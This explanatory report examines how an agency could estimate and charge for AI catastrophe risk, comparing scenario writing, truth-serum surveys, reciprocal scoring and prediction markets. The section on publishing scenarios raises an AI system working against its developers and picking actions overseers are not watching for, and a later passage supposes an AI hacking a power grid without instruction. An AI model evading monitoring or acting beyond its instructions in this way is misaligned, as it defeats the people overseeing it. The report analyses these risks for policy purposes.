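This correction would help much less with rare disasters. Suppose 20 separate scenarios each have a true probability of 0.1%, and underwriters put every one at 1%. The total is 20% instead of 2%, but it is below 100%, so it doesn't reveal the error. A better check would be to ask another group how likely it is that at least one disaster of that size happens, and compare its answer with the sum. A large gap would show that at least one group was wrong.

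### Linked disasters

The basic model treats disasters as independent, but one may lead to another. A newly discovered software flaw can set off a series of attacks, and a power failure can halt transport and financial markets.

Suppose two disasters each have a 1% chance of happening this year and would each cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion whether or not they are connected. The chance of losing $200 billion is 0.01% if they are independent and 1% if one always causes the other. A fee based on expected loss would be the same in both cases, but an insurer with $150 billion would be 100 times more likely to go bankrupt in the second.

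The expected loss itself rises when disasters make each other worse. A hospital can cope with a cloud outage more easily if it still has electricity. If the two disasters always happen together and cost $300 billion in total instead of $200 billion, the expected loss is $3 billion. Carpenter and colleagues argue that writing scenarios would still help and that they could adapt the model to such links. That seems right, but the agency would need scenarios about combinations of disasters. Twenty types of disaster make 190 pairs, so it would have to choose the most dangerous.

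### Whether to publish

Publishing scenarios lets other people find mistakes, prepare defenses and suggest new dangers, but it could also give attackers ideas. Carpenter and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system working against its developers could learn which actions people were watching for and choose others. They suggest keeping some scenarios private, though this would make it harder to share information and combine estimates.

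How much secrecy hinders an estimate depends on what the agency is asking for. To estimate the loss from a cloud outage, an insurer needs to know which services fail and for how long, but not how anyone caused the failure. The agency can safely publish the details the insurer needs, as the Treasury does. To estimate the probability, a forecaster needs to know how difficult the steps are, and those details are the most useful to an attacker. An agency could publish the damage and the final probability while showing the steps only to a small group of vetted forecasters. But then fewer forecasters would work on the probability, which affects the fee most, and it would receive less outside criticism.

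Publishing a scenario can also make its forecast out of date. If a company reads the scenario and fixes the weakness it describes, the disaster becomes less likely, and the agency should lower its estimate.

### Who should write them

The Treasury's data call shows that a government department can write the scenarios, but government bodies can lose their independence or disappear. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, notes that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute in less than two years. Universities may be no safer, since Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Bodies that depend on industry money tend to drift toward the industry consensus.

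The think tank proposes an independent institute that would write scenario analyses for regulators. It would be located away from political capitals and have an endowment that donors could not take back. Spending $5 million a year on scenarios would require $125 million of endowment if the institute could safely withdraw 4% a year.

Even if the institute were independent of government, its writers would not know about failures that AI developers see only inside their own systems, so developers should be able to submit scenarios. But developers should not decide which scenarios go on the list, because each one they kept off would lower their fees. Insurers have a similar conflict of interest over disasters they would have to cover.

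In a program like Trout's, the agency would still make the final choice of scenarios. Lobbyists would probably find it easier to get a scenario dropped than to get its official cost reduced, since few people notice an omission. The agency could make scenarios harder to drop by paying several outside teams to write them and publishing its reasons for each rejection, without any dangerous details.

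## How can experts be paid for honest probabilities when the outcome may never be seen?

Once an agency has a list of scenarios, it must ask people how likely each one is and give them a reason to answer carefully and honestly. The usual method is to wait for the outcome, then pay the people whose forecasts were closest. For AI catastrophes, Trout would instead use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays each expert according to how the other experts answer. The mathematics works under strict assumptions, and people in experiments lie less when told about the rule. But none of these experiments concerned rare disasters or companies with millions of dollars at stake, and the rule can still pay experts who all make the same mistake.

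### Scoring rules that need an outcome

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score, which a sponsor can use to set a payment. The best known is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a dam has a 10% chance of failing. Reporting 10% gives an average score of 0.09, while reporting either 0% or 20% gives 0.10. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if, as here, honest reporting gives the best average score.

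The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so it is ln(p) if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Higher scores are better.

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters for rare events. Suppose a forecaster believes that a disaster has a 0.1% chance but reports 0.01%, and the sponsor pays $1 million per point. The false report costs the forecaster an average of 81 cents under the Brier score and about $1,400 under the logarithmic score. If the agency believed the report, its estimate of the expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster would fall from $1 billion to $100 million.

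Both rules need a known outcome to determine the payment. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the forecaster does best by reporting a zero chance of bankruptcy, whatever the real danger. Forecasts of a global catastrophe have the same problem. Long delays also shrink the reward, since $100,000 paid in 50 years is worth only about $8,700 today at 5% interest.

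An agency could still use an ordinary scoring rule for a scenario like the $20 billion outage in the worked fee example, by asking experts about the coming year and paying them when it ends. It needs a different method for disasters that are decades away or that might leave nobody alive to settle the forecasts.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, published the Bayesian Truth Serum in *Science* in 2004. Each respondent chooses an answer from a list and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. The choice earns an information score:

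Information score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean. The score is positive if an answer turns out to be more common than respondents predicted, and negative if it is less common. The predictions earn a separate score:

Prediction score = x₁ ln(y₁ ÷ x₁) + x₂ ln(y₂ ÷ x₂) + … + xₘ ln(yₘ ÷ xₘ)

Each x is the actual share choosing an answer, and each y is the respondent's prediction of that share. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores below zero. The respondent's total is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where α is a positive weight. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, set α to 1, which makes everyone's totals add up to zero.

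Suppose an agency asks whether the chance of a disaster is "1% or more" or "below 1%". Everyone predicts that 20% of the experts will choose "1% or more", but 30% do. The information scores are:

"1% or more": ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.41

"Below 1%": ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.13

Everyone also loses 0.03 points for the inaccurate prediction. If the agency pays a flat $5,000 plus $10,000 per point, an expert who chose "1% or more" receives about $8,800 and one who chose "below 1%" receives about $3,400. The agency can make these payments the same day, without knowing which answer is right.

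### Why honesty pays

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains the idea with a survey about cheating on taxes. People who cheat tend to give higher estimates of how common cheating is than honest taxpayers do. They therefore expect the average prediction of cheating to be too low, so they expect "yes, I have cheated" to be surprisingly common. Honest taxpayers expect "no" to be surprisingly common for the same reason.

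The same reasoning can apply to evidence about AI. Suppose experts initially agree that a new system has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a safe one has none. If the system is dangerous, 40% of experts will find worrying evidence, and if it is safe, 10% will.

An expert who finds worrying evidence should conclude that the system is 80% likely to be dangerous, which makes the chance of disaster 1.6%. For an expert who finds none, those probabilities should be 40% and 0.8%. The table shows each expert's expected information score for each answer if everyone else is honest.

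| Expert's evidence | Expected share choosing "1% or more" | Score for "1% or more" | Score for "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 34% | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Not worrying | 22% | −0.33 | 0.02 |

Both experts do best by telling the truth. The worried expert expects to be in a minority but still gains by answering honestly. A rule that paid people for agreeing with the majority would encourage that expert to lie.

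Prelec proved that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the rule to training language models, restates the result in terms of information, with an honest respondent earning the average amount by which their answer shifts a peer's belief.

The proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs, and that people with the same evidence draw the same conclusions about how others will answer. The group must also be large enough that one answer barely changes the shares. Weaver and Prelec accept that real surveys are unlikely to meet these conditions. Lehmann notes that people in published data sets often start with very different beliefs.

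Different starting beliefs can reverse the incentive to be honest. Suppose worried experts think their colleagues are in denial and predict that only 15% will choose "1% or more". Skeptics, who often read public warnings about AI, predict 30%. A worried expert who knows both predictions expects "1% or more", the honest answer, to be rarer than the group predicts, and would earn more by choosing "below 1%".

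Honesty is also only one of several equilibria. If every expert chose an answer by tossing a coin and expected the others to do the same, about half would choose each answer. Every score would be close to zero, and an expert who did some research would earn no more than the rest. With α set to 1, honest answers also score zero on average, so the experts as a group would lose nothing by tossing coins and would avoid the work.

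### Putting probabilities into bands

The Bayesian Truth Serum requires a fixed list of answers, so an agency couldn't use it if experts were free to give any probability, such as 0.13%. The agency would have to offer bands, perhaps "0.01% to 0.1%" and "0.1% to 1%". For a $1 trillion disaster, the first band covers fees from $100 million to $1 billion.

Narrower bands would give a more precise fee but make the scores less stable. If 100 experts are spread evenly over 20 bands, each band has five, and one more person choosing a band would raise that band's information score by 0.18. That is more than the worried expert's average score for honesty in the table. Later versions of the rule can work with as few as three people, but they are more complicated.

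The rule also ignores the order of the bands, so an expert gets no credit for being close. Lehmann describes a survey by Zhou and colleagues (2019), who asked energy experts to choose among seven bands for future price changes. In the Australian results, experts who expected oil prices to rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, would have received high scores. Those who chose the band in between, 26% to 50%, would have received a negative score, which makes no sense as a judgement of their forecasts.

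After paying the experts, the agency still has to combine their answers. If nine experts choose a band centered on 0.01% and one chooses a band centered on 1%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is 0.109%. For a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million with the median and $1.09 billion with the mean. Trout doesn't choose between them, and the scores don't determine which to use.

### Outnumbering the developers

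Trout's first safeguard against developers who understate the danger is a large majority of independent experts. Ten liars among 100 respondents would have a limited effect on the result. If 30% of the other 90 chose "1% or more", the total share would be 27%, still above the 20% prediction in the example.

Independent experts may be hard to find, because many AI researchers have worked for or received money from developers, or hope to. Others want the government to slow AI development and might overstate the risk. As Lehmann explains, these rules assume that respondents don't care what the sponsor does with their answers. An expert who would give up $5,000 to make AI development more expensive doesn't fit that assumption.

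Outnumbering developers also weakens Trout's main reason for including them, that they know things outsiders don't. Suppose five of the 100 respondents have seen an alarming test result inside a company. They choose "1% or more", and the other 95, who don't know about the test, choose "below 1%". If the average prediction was that 10% would choose "1% or more", the five insiders score ln(0.05 ÷ 0.10) = −0.69. They would have scored higher by hiding what they knew. The rule rewards private evidence when other people are likely to have similar evidence, but few people know a company secret.

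### Paying developers more, or leaving out their answers

Survey payments would have to be very large to outweigh what a developer saves from a lower fee. Suppose the fee for a $1 trillion disaster depends on the average of 100 estimates. A developer that believes the chance is 0.3% but reports zero lowers the average by 0.003 percentage points, which saves it $30 million. In the earlier table, the worried expert gained about 0.3 points from honesty, so the agency would have to pay about $100 million per point to make honesty worthwhile. At that rate, each expert who scored −0.16 in total in the first example would owe $16 million, so the agency could hardly use the same rate for everyone.

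A better solution is to calculate each developer's fee without its own answer, but a developer can then overstate the risk to make its competitors pay more. Trout sees this as useful because it discourages developers from conspiring to understate the risk. They face a prisoner's dilemma in which all would pay less if they cooperated, but each has a reason to break the agreement and raise the others' fees. The survey payments would still have to be large enough to offset the incentive to exaggerate.

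Developers could still gain by understating a risk they share. If five developers agreed to report zero instead of 0.3%, the other four false reports would save each developer about $120 million on the disaster above. In a single survey, each would do at least as well by breaking the agreement. But Trout's survey might take place every year, and a developer that raised its competitors' fees this year could expect them to retaliate the next. That threat might keep everyone's answers low.

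Developers would also want a low official estimate to avoid regulation, and each developer's answer contributes to that estimate even if the agency ignores it when setting that developer's own fee. Developers can influence the independent experts too, whose answers count toward the fee. A company could lower its fee without lying in the survey by publishing its reassuring test results and keeping the alarming ones secret.

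### Collusion and earlier surveys

Trout's fines and whistleblower rewards could work against an explicit agreement, which leaves messages and witnesses. They would do less to stop companies that never make an agreement but give low answers because they see that low answers suit them all.

An experiment with peer prediction, a related method that also compares people's answers, shows how easily this can happen. Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple version repeatedly and told them what each combination of answers would pay. Lehmann recounts that the workers soon began coordinating on false answers that paid more. A control group that received a flat payment was more truthful. The game was unusually easy to exploit, and an annual survey would give developers fewer chances to learn to coordinate. But developers would have far more money at stake, and Lehmann finds that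 no existing method fully prevents collusion.

Trout would also ban participants from surveying experts shortly before the government does. If everyone has just read that 30% of experts chose "1% or more", everyone will predict 30%. The information score is then ln(0.30 ÷ 0.30), which is zero, so experts earn nothing extra for answering honestly.

The ban wouldn't apply to universities or newspapers, which regularly publish surveys of AI researchers. The government's own previous survey would cause the same problem. Even if the agency kept the answers secret, developers could learn a lot about them from the fee scale. Respondents would then earn extra only for evidence that had appeared since the last survey. That may be enough in a field that changes as fast as AI, but not for an old danger with little news.

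### What the experiments found

Most experiments have tested whether people stop lying about themselves. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognized from lists. A third of the items were made up, such as the politician "Michail Stoika", so anyone who claimed to recognize them was lying or careless. The researchers paid some participants extra for every item they claimed to recognize. The table shows the share of made-up items that people claimed to recognize in the first two experiments, which had 133 and 117 participants.

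| Incentive | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 24% |
| Payment for claiming to recognize items | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Both | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the payments for exaggerating, but Weaver and Prelec had deliberately made honesty more profitable. In the first experiment, participants offered both incentives could gain about $4.17 by claiming to recognize everything, compared with an expected $8.33 for answering honestly. An agency would similarly need to make honesty pay more than dishonesty, which could save a developer millions of dollars.

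In another of the experiments, people voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to the arts. When the vote was real, 44% were in favor, compared with 76% when it was hypothetical and 47% when it was hypothetical with the truth serum. The truth serum had a smaller effect in an earlier experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), where 40% voted for real donations, 81% for hypothetical ones and 66% for hypothetical ones with the truth serum.

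Frank and colleagues tested the rule on much larger groups. They asked 3,854 online workers to toss a coin five times and paid them one cent for each head they reported. Tails made up 43% of the reported tosses in the control group and 47% in the truth serum group, so the rule closed more than half of the gap between the control group and the 50% expected from honest reporting. The rule also reduced cheating in a dice experiment with about 1,000 people in each of three groups.

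These results may have little to do with the formula. The researchers told participants that an algorithm could detect honest answers, but did not explain how it worked. In the dice experiment, people who could see the score for each answer were not significantly more honest than people who had only heard about the algorithm. Frank and colleagues accept that much of the improvement may come from the threat of a truth detector, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". Coin tosses are also a poor test, because one person's result is not evidence about anyone else's.

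Weaver and Prelec found some evidence that the scores themselves affect how honestly people answer. They showed 27 people their payment after each answer, without explaining the scoring rule or asking them to be honest. The participants claimed to recognize fewer invented items as they went on, so they seem to have learned that false claims cost them money.

The government could not rely on intimidation with AI developers, who could hire economists to work out the most profitable answer. A full explanation can also backfire with ordinary respondents. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson told participants a probability and asked them to report it under a proper scoring rule. When the researchers explained the payments clearly, more than 40% of reports were wrong, and only 15% of participants were consistently truthful.

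Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways of paying for answers that nobody can check, called the evidence for them "sparse and generally weak", and advised against using them in policy for now. None of the truth serum experiments above asked about a rare disaster. Lehmann compares these methods with asking people for their opinions and paying a flat fee, which often works well. A flat fee might be enough for independent experts. Developers have a much stronger reason to lie, but the experiments give little reason to think that the truth serum would stop them.

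### Reciprocal scoring

A simpler approach is to pay forecasters for predicting what another group will say. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two groups that work separately. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer the prediction is. Forecasters can give exact probabilities, so the agency doesn't need bands. But it should compare the probabilities as ratios or logarithms, because the ordinary difference between 0.01% and 0.1% is tiny.

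The method depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful research. Each of these is an equilibrium. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the group always does careful research, only the third remains an equilibrium, because any other answer would lose them the prize. The method therefore needs forecasters with a reputation for accuracy and effort.

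Information that only one person has is again a problem, since a forecaster who alone knows something should leave it out of the forecast. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful but obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams don't solve the problem for a confidential test result at an AI company, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

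In the main test, the researchers randomly split 1,284 online participants into three groups and gave them ten forecasting tasks. They paid one group for accuracy once the outcomes were known. They paid another for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. The third group had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third.

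This is the most encouraging result for any of these methods, because it measured accuracy as well as honesty. But the participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate group, the superforecasters, rather than those of people like themselves. They had good reason to think those forecasts would be close to the truth, and Lehmann points out that two groups of equal skill might behave differently.

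In a second study, teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams largely agreed, but nobody could observe what would have happened under the other policies, so the agreement doesn't show that they were right.

Reciprocal scoring is also the only method here that researchers have used for AI catastrophe. Hadshar describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity. For questions about dates after 2030, the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants who predicted these answers well tended to think catastrophe was less likely. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but among the fifth of AI experts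 with the best reciprocal scores, the median was 0.24%.

An agency that trusted only the best scorers would therefore have cut the experts' estimate by more than 90%. That would be a mistake on this evidence, because the top fifth contained only five AI experts and no one knows whether people with good reciprocal scores also make more accurate forecasts over many decades. Superforecasters beat the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often talk to each other, so they may already have known each other's opinions.

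### Honest answers can still be wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they reward honesty but can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. If every expert believes that a disaster has a 0.01% chance when the true figure is 1%, the Bayesian Truth Serum will not lower anyone's payment. Reciprocal scoring may even pay people to repeat the mistake, because a forecaster who notices it is still paid for predicting the answers of a group that hasn't.

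One reply is that an informed minority can reveal the majority's mistake. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a method in *Nature* that does this with the same two questions as the truth serum. It selects the answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. When they asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people said yes, because it is a large, famous city. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but expected most people to get it wrong. "No" was therefore more common than predicted, and the method selected it. Across questions on subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, the method made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

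Later results are less impressive. Lehmann reports that Wilkening and colleagues (2022) replicated the original study but found no significant improvement over majority voting in a new study. Palley and Soll (2019) used a related method to combine forecasts of college basketball games, and it reduced errors by only about 1% compared with a simple average. In a study of American football, even participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

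The method works for the Philadelphia question because the minority knows a fact and understands why others don't. But in disagreements about AI, each side can explain the other's supposed mistake. Worried experts think skeptics have overlooked the danger, while skeptics think worried experts have been swayed by vivid stories. A surprisingly popular answer could therefore come from better knowledge or from a poor guess about what colleagues believe.

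Another response is to tie the unanswerable questions to ones that time will answer. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose using reciprocal scores alongside ordinary ones and trusting them only as far as they measurably improve forecasts, for example by predicting events that people can check. A related approach scores each forecaster's predictions against the outcomes when these are known, and against the group's combined forecast when they are not. In two tournaments, this identified the best forecasters sooner than their track records alone did.

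Choice-matching makes the connection more direct. Respondents might choose a band for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and also estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause $1 billion of damage next year. Each person's payment depends partly on the accuracy of their own cyberattack forecast and partly on the accuracy of forecasts by others who chose the same catastrophe band. Worried experts should then choose a high band if they think people who share their view will forecast cyberattacks better than others will. If respondents see no connection between the two questions, the incentive disappears. In a Warsaw study that paired solar panels with reforestation, only 54% of people thought support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite.

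An agency could also ask more questions whose answers it can check. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty even if there is only some chance that the sponsor will check the answer. The agency could ask developers and independent experts to predict how each new model would perform on an expensive safety test, then run the test on one model in ten, chosen at random. Paying ten times as much for forecasts about the tested models would create the same average incentive as testing every model. Developers would be forecasting the performance of their own systems, which they know best, and would lose money if a test showed that their forecasts were wrong. Someone would still have to estimate how much a bad test result raises the chance of a catastrophe.

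## Can a prediction market put a probability on an AI catastrophe?

A prediction market pays anyone who is right, so an agency doesn't have to decide in advance who counts as an expert. It suits disasters that people will survive, can measure and will know about soon. For the worst AI scenarios, the market price can be far from the probability. Nobody collects after extinction, long contracts earn traders very little, and money is worth more to people in a disaster than in an ordinary year. Economists and computer scientists have proposed several fixes, but none solves all of these problems while still checking forecasts against what happens.

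### How a price forms

On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, a Yes contract pays $1 if an event happens by a set date, and a No contract pays $1 if it doesn't. Suppose one trader offers 3 cents for Yes on a week-long failure of a major cloud provider this year, and another offers 97 cents for No. The exchange pairs the two offers, holds the dollar and later pays it to whoever was right. Someone who puts the chance at 5% might offer 4 cents for Yes, raising the price. In liquid markets, which have plenty of buyers and sellers, people generally read such prices as probabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

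Informed traders can profit only if others lose money to them. If everyone on an exchange is careful and trades only for profit, an offer to buy suggests that the buyer knows something the seller doesn't, so nobody sensible accepts it. A busy market therefore needs people who trade for fun or to protect themselves from a loss. Sports fans make up much of the group that trades for fun, and sports account for more than 85% of trading on Kalshi. A company that would lose millions in a cloud outage might pay slightly too much for Yes contracts on an outage as a kind of insurance.

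Where such people are scarce, a sponsor can pay instead. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed an automated trader for this purpose that always offers to buy and sell. It rewards each person for improving on the previous price, using the logarithmic score described earlier:

If the event happens: profit = b × ln(new price ÷ old price)

If it doesn't: profit = b × ln((1 − new price) ÷ (1 − old price))

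The sponsor chooses b, which determines the size of the subsidy. Suppose the price of a catastrophe contract is 1 cent, and a $100,000 study would show that the true chance is 3%. The average profit from moving the price to 3 cents would cover the study only if b were at least about $7.6 million. With b at that level, the sponsor could owe up to $35 million if the catastrophe happened. Few researchers could afford to make the trade, because they would have a 3% chance of winning about $8.3 million and a 97% chance of losing $155,000 on top of the cost of the study.

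### Nobody collects after extinction

Take a contract that pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe of any kind. The true chance is 5% for a catastrophe that people survive and 3% for extinction, which leaves 92% for neither. An accurate price would be 8 cents. But traders who value only payouts they can spend will ignore the 3%, since winning and losing are worth the same to them if everyone is dead. They will buy Yes until the possible gain in the 5% case matches the possible loss in the 92% case:

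0.05 × (1 − price) = 0.92 × price

The price is 5/97 of a dollar, or about 5.2 cents. If the chance of extinction were 30% instead of 3%, the total risk would be 35%, but the price would rise only to 7.1 cents. A contract on extinction alone would be worthless to these traders at any probability.

A smaller disaster could have the same effect if it closed the exchange or the banks that hold the exchange's money. An agency that based a fee on the market price would leave out the most expensive part of the risk.

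### Money tied up for 20 years

Traders have to put down their money at the start. Suppose a 20-year contract trades at 5 cents, and a trader is certain that the event won't happen. A No contract costs 95 cents and pays $1 after 20 years, which is a return of about 0.26% a year if the exchange pays no interest on deposits. The same 95 cents in a safe bond paying 4% a year would grow to $2.08. The trader has no reason to correct the price, so an overpriced contract can stay overpriced for years.

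The errors can be large. If the true probability is 8%, a trader who can earn 4% elsewhere will buy Yes only below 3.7 cents, and No only when Yes costs more than 58 cents. Between those prices, such traders do better to stay out, so people who trade for other reasons set the price.

Most of that range lies above 8 cents, so tied-up money tends to leave the price of an unlikely disaster too high, while the payout problem pushes it too low. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel, because the payout error depends on the chance of extinction, while the error from tied-up money depends on interest rates and the length of the contract.

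An exchange can largely solve this problem by paying interest, as Kalshi began doing on open positions in 2024. Shorter contracts also help, because the same bet on No would return 5.3% on a one-year contract overpriced at 5 cents.

### A dollar is worth more in a disaster

Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because they will need the money badly if the house burns down. Traders may pay too much for a disaster contract for the same reason. If p is the true probability, and m is how much more a dollar is worth to traders in the disaster than otherwise, then:

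Price = p × m ÷ (p × m + 1 − p)

The table shows the price of a contract on a disaster with a true probability of 2%.

| Value of a dollar in the disaster | Price |
|---|---|
| Same as usual | 2.0 cents |
| Twice as much | 3.9 cents |
| Eight times as much | 14.0 cents |
| A tenth as much | 0.2 cents |

In the common economic model, a disaster that halved people's incomes would double the value of a dollar if η, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's theorem, were 1, and raise it eightfold if η were 3. The last row describes a collapse that leaves little to buy. Economists disagree about η, and nobody knows how an AI disaster would affect incomes, so an agency could not confidently correct prices for this premium, whether in a prediction market or in catastrophe bonds.

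### Thin trading

The head of the forecasting start-up FutureSearch, writing in the magazine Asterisk (2026), counted 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket about risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures. Total trading came to $3.8 billion, an average of about $1.3 million per contract, but the median was only $82,000. All the markets on AI together had $25 million. Most are about which company will have the best model on a certain date, and the author doubts that anyone choosing a supplier or writing a regulation could learn much from them. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts that compete with these markets, though the figures are simple counts.

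Kalshi tried more useful questions in 2021, with weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations that attracted about $8,000 each. A contract on whether Germany would exceed 35,000 cases traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and cases did exceed that number. Asterisk lists this as one of several big misses, although some events forecast at 3% will happen even when the forecasts are well calibrated.

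Asterisk also reports finding no news story that began with a prediction market. A danger usually has to be well known before enough people will trade on it, so markets can track a known risk from day to day but are less likely to reveal a new one.

### Manipulation and inside information

If a developer's fee depended on a market price, the developer could save a lot of money by pushing the price down. Suppose the price in the subsidized market above is 3 cents and the true chance of disaster is 3%. Lowering the price to 1 cent would cut the fee for a $1 trillion disaster by $20 billion. The developer would lose about $8.3 million on the trade if the disaster happened but earn $155,000 if it didn't, so it would have a 97% chance of making money even without the lower fee. Other traders could expect to profit on average by pushing the price back up, but they would have a 97% chance of losing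 money. The developer might not care about losing its bet if the disaster would bankrupt it anyway.

Terrorists could do something similar. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, warns in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that people planning an attack could buy No to make it look unlikely and draw attention away from the target.

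Markets can reward an expert for knowing something that nobody else knows, an advantage over the Bayesian Truth Serum, which can penalize the expert for it. An employee who has seen an alarming test result could buy Yes at 1 cent and make a large profit if the danger became public. But US law forbids trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to keep it secret. In April 2026 the CFTC accused a member of the US military of using secret information about an operation to trade contracts about Nicolás Maduro, then Venezuela's president. Enforcing this law keeps some of the best-informed people out of the market. Allowing them to trade would give them a reason to sell their employers' secrets, and perhaps to cause the event they had bet on.

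### Deciding whether it happened

To settle a prediction market on an AI catastrophe, somebody has to rule on whether AI caused the disaster. If hackers use a chatbot to write part of the code for an attack, or a bank's software fails after an AI system edited it, reasonable people could disagree about the cause for years. Even simple questions can lead to disputes. In 2025, traders in a Polymarket market with more than $200 million of trades fought over whether a jacket worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was a suit.

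Disputes matter most when the event is unlikely. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, and if it doesn't happen, there is a 1% chance that the exchange will wrongly settle the contract as Yes. A fair price for a contract that pays $1 on Yes is then about 1.1 cents, and about 1 cent of that comes from the chance of a wrong ruling.

### What US law allows

Terrorism contracts have a difficult political history. In 2003 the Pentagon canceled a planned market on events in the Middle East a day after two senators condemned it as betting on terrorism. In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC power to block contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or something similar if they are contrary to the public interest. The agency's 2011 rule, as written, went further and banned contracts involving any of these activities outright.

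On December 4, 2026, the CFTC approved a replacement rule with no automatic ban. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the agency can review a contract for 90 days, and that an exchange may keep it listed if the review ends without an order. But the CFTC expects to find that contracts settling directly on terrorism, assassination or war are against the public interest in "the overwhelming majority of cases". The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to overturn it, according to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*, though the president could veto that. The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026) describes a separate dispute, mostly about sports, over whether states can regulate these markets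 as gambling.

The version the CFTC proposed in June 2026 explains how the agency interprets these categories. The first row of the table is close to one of the CFTC's own examples, and the other rows apply the agency's reasoning to AI.

| What the contract pays on | Likely treatment under the June proposal |
|---|---|
| A political group's cyberattack cuts off New York's electricity for over a day | Counts as terrorism, so the CFTC would very likely block it |
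| Criminals use AI to steal $1 billion from a bank | Counts as unlawful activity, so the CFTC would very likely block it |
| A cloud provider fails for a week, for any reason | Counts as terrorism or war unless the terms exclude attacks |
| Total US losses from cybercrime in a year | Probably acceptable, like a general crime rate |
| A regulator orders a company to withdraw an AI model | Falls outside these categories |

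An exchange could save the cloud contract by excluding attacks, but the price would then leave out one of the main ways AI might cause an outage. The categories also fit loss of control poorly. If an AI system hacked a power grid without human instruction, it isn't clear whether that would count as unlawful activity, since criminal laws apply to people.

### Refuge tickets

Hanson proposes solving the payout problem by trading something that stays valuable until just before the catastrophe. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter in a mine, stocked with food and power, and a ticket that gives its owner a place there on a particular date. The ticket's price should rise with the chance of a disaster in which the shelter would save the owner's life. His later essay *Compare Refuge, Resort* puts the cost of one design at $2 million for 36 people for four years, or just under $14,000 per person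 per year.

The price would also vary with interest rates and general wealth. To correct for this, Hanson would build an equally basic but unprotected resort beside each refuge and measure how many resort tickets people will give for one refuge ticket. Changes in the economy should affect both prices in about the same way. Suppose a resort ticket costs $500 and a refuge ticket for the same month costs $1,500. The extra $1,000 implies a 0.1% chance of needing the refuge if buyers value a place there during a disaster at $1 million, or a 0.01% chance if they value it at $10 million.

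Nobody knows that value, so refuge tickets are better for comparing risks than for measuring them. Some tickets could be valid only if the government adopts a certain policy, and others only if it doesn't. If the extra cost of a refuge ticket were $2,000 with the policy and $1,000 without it, traders would seem to expect the policy to double the risk.

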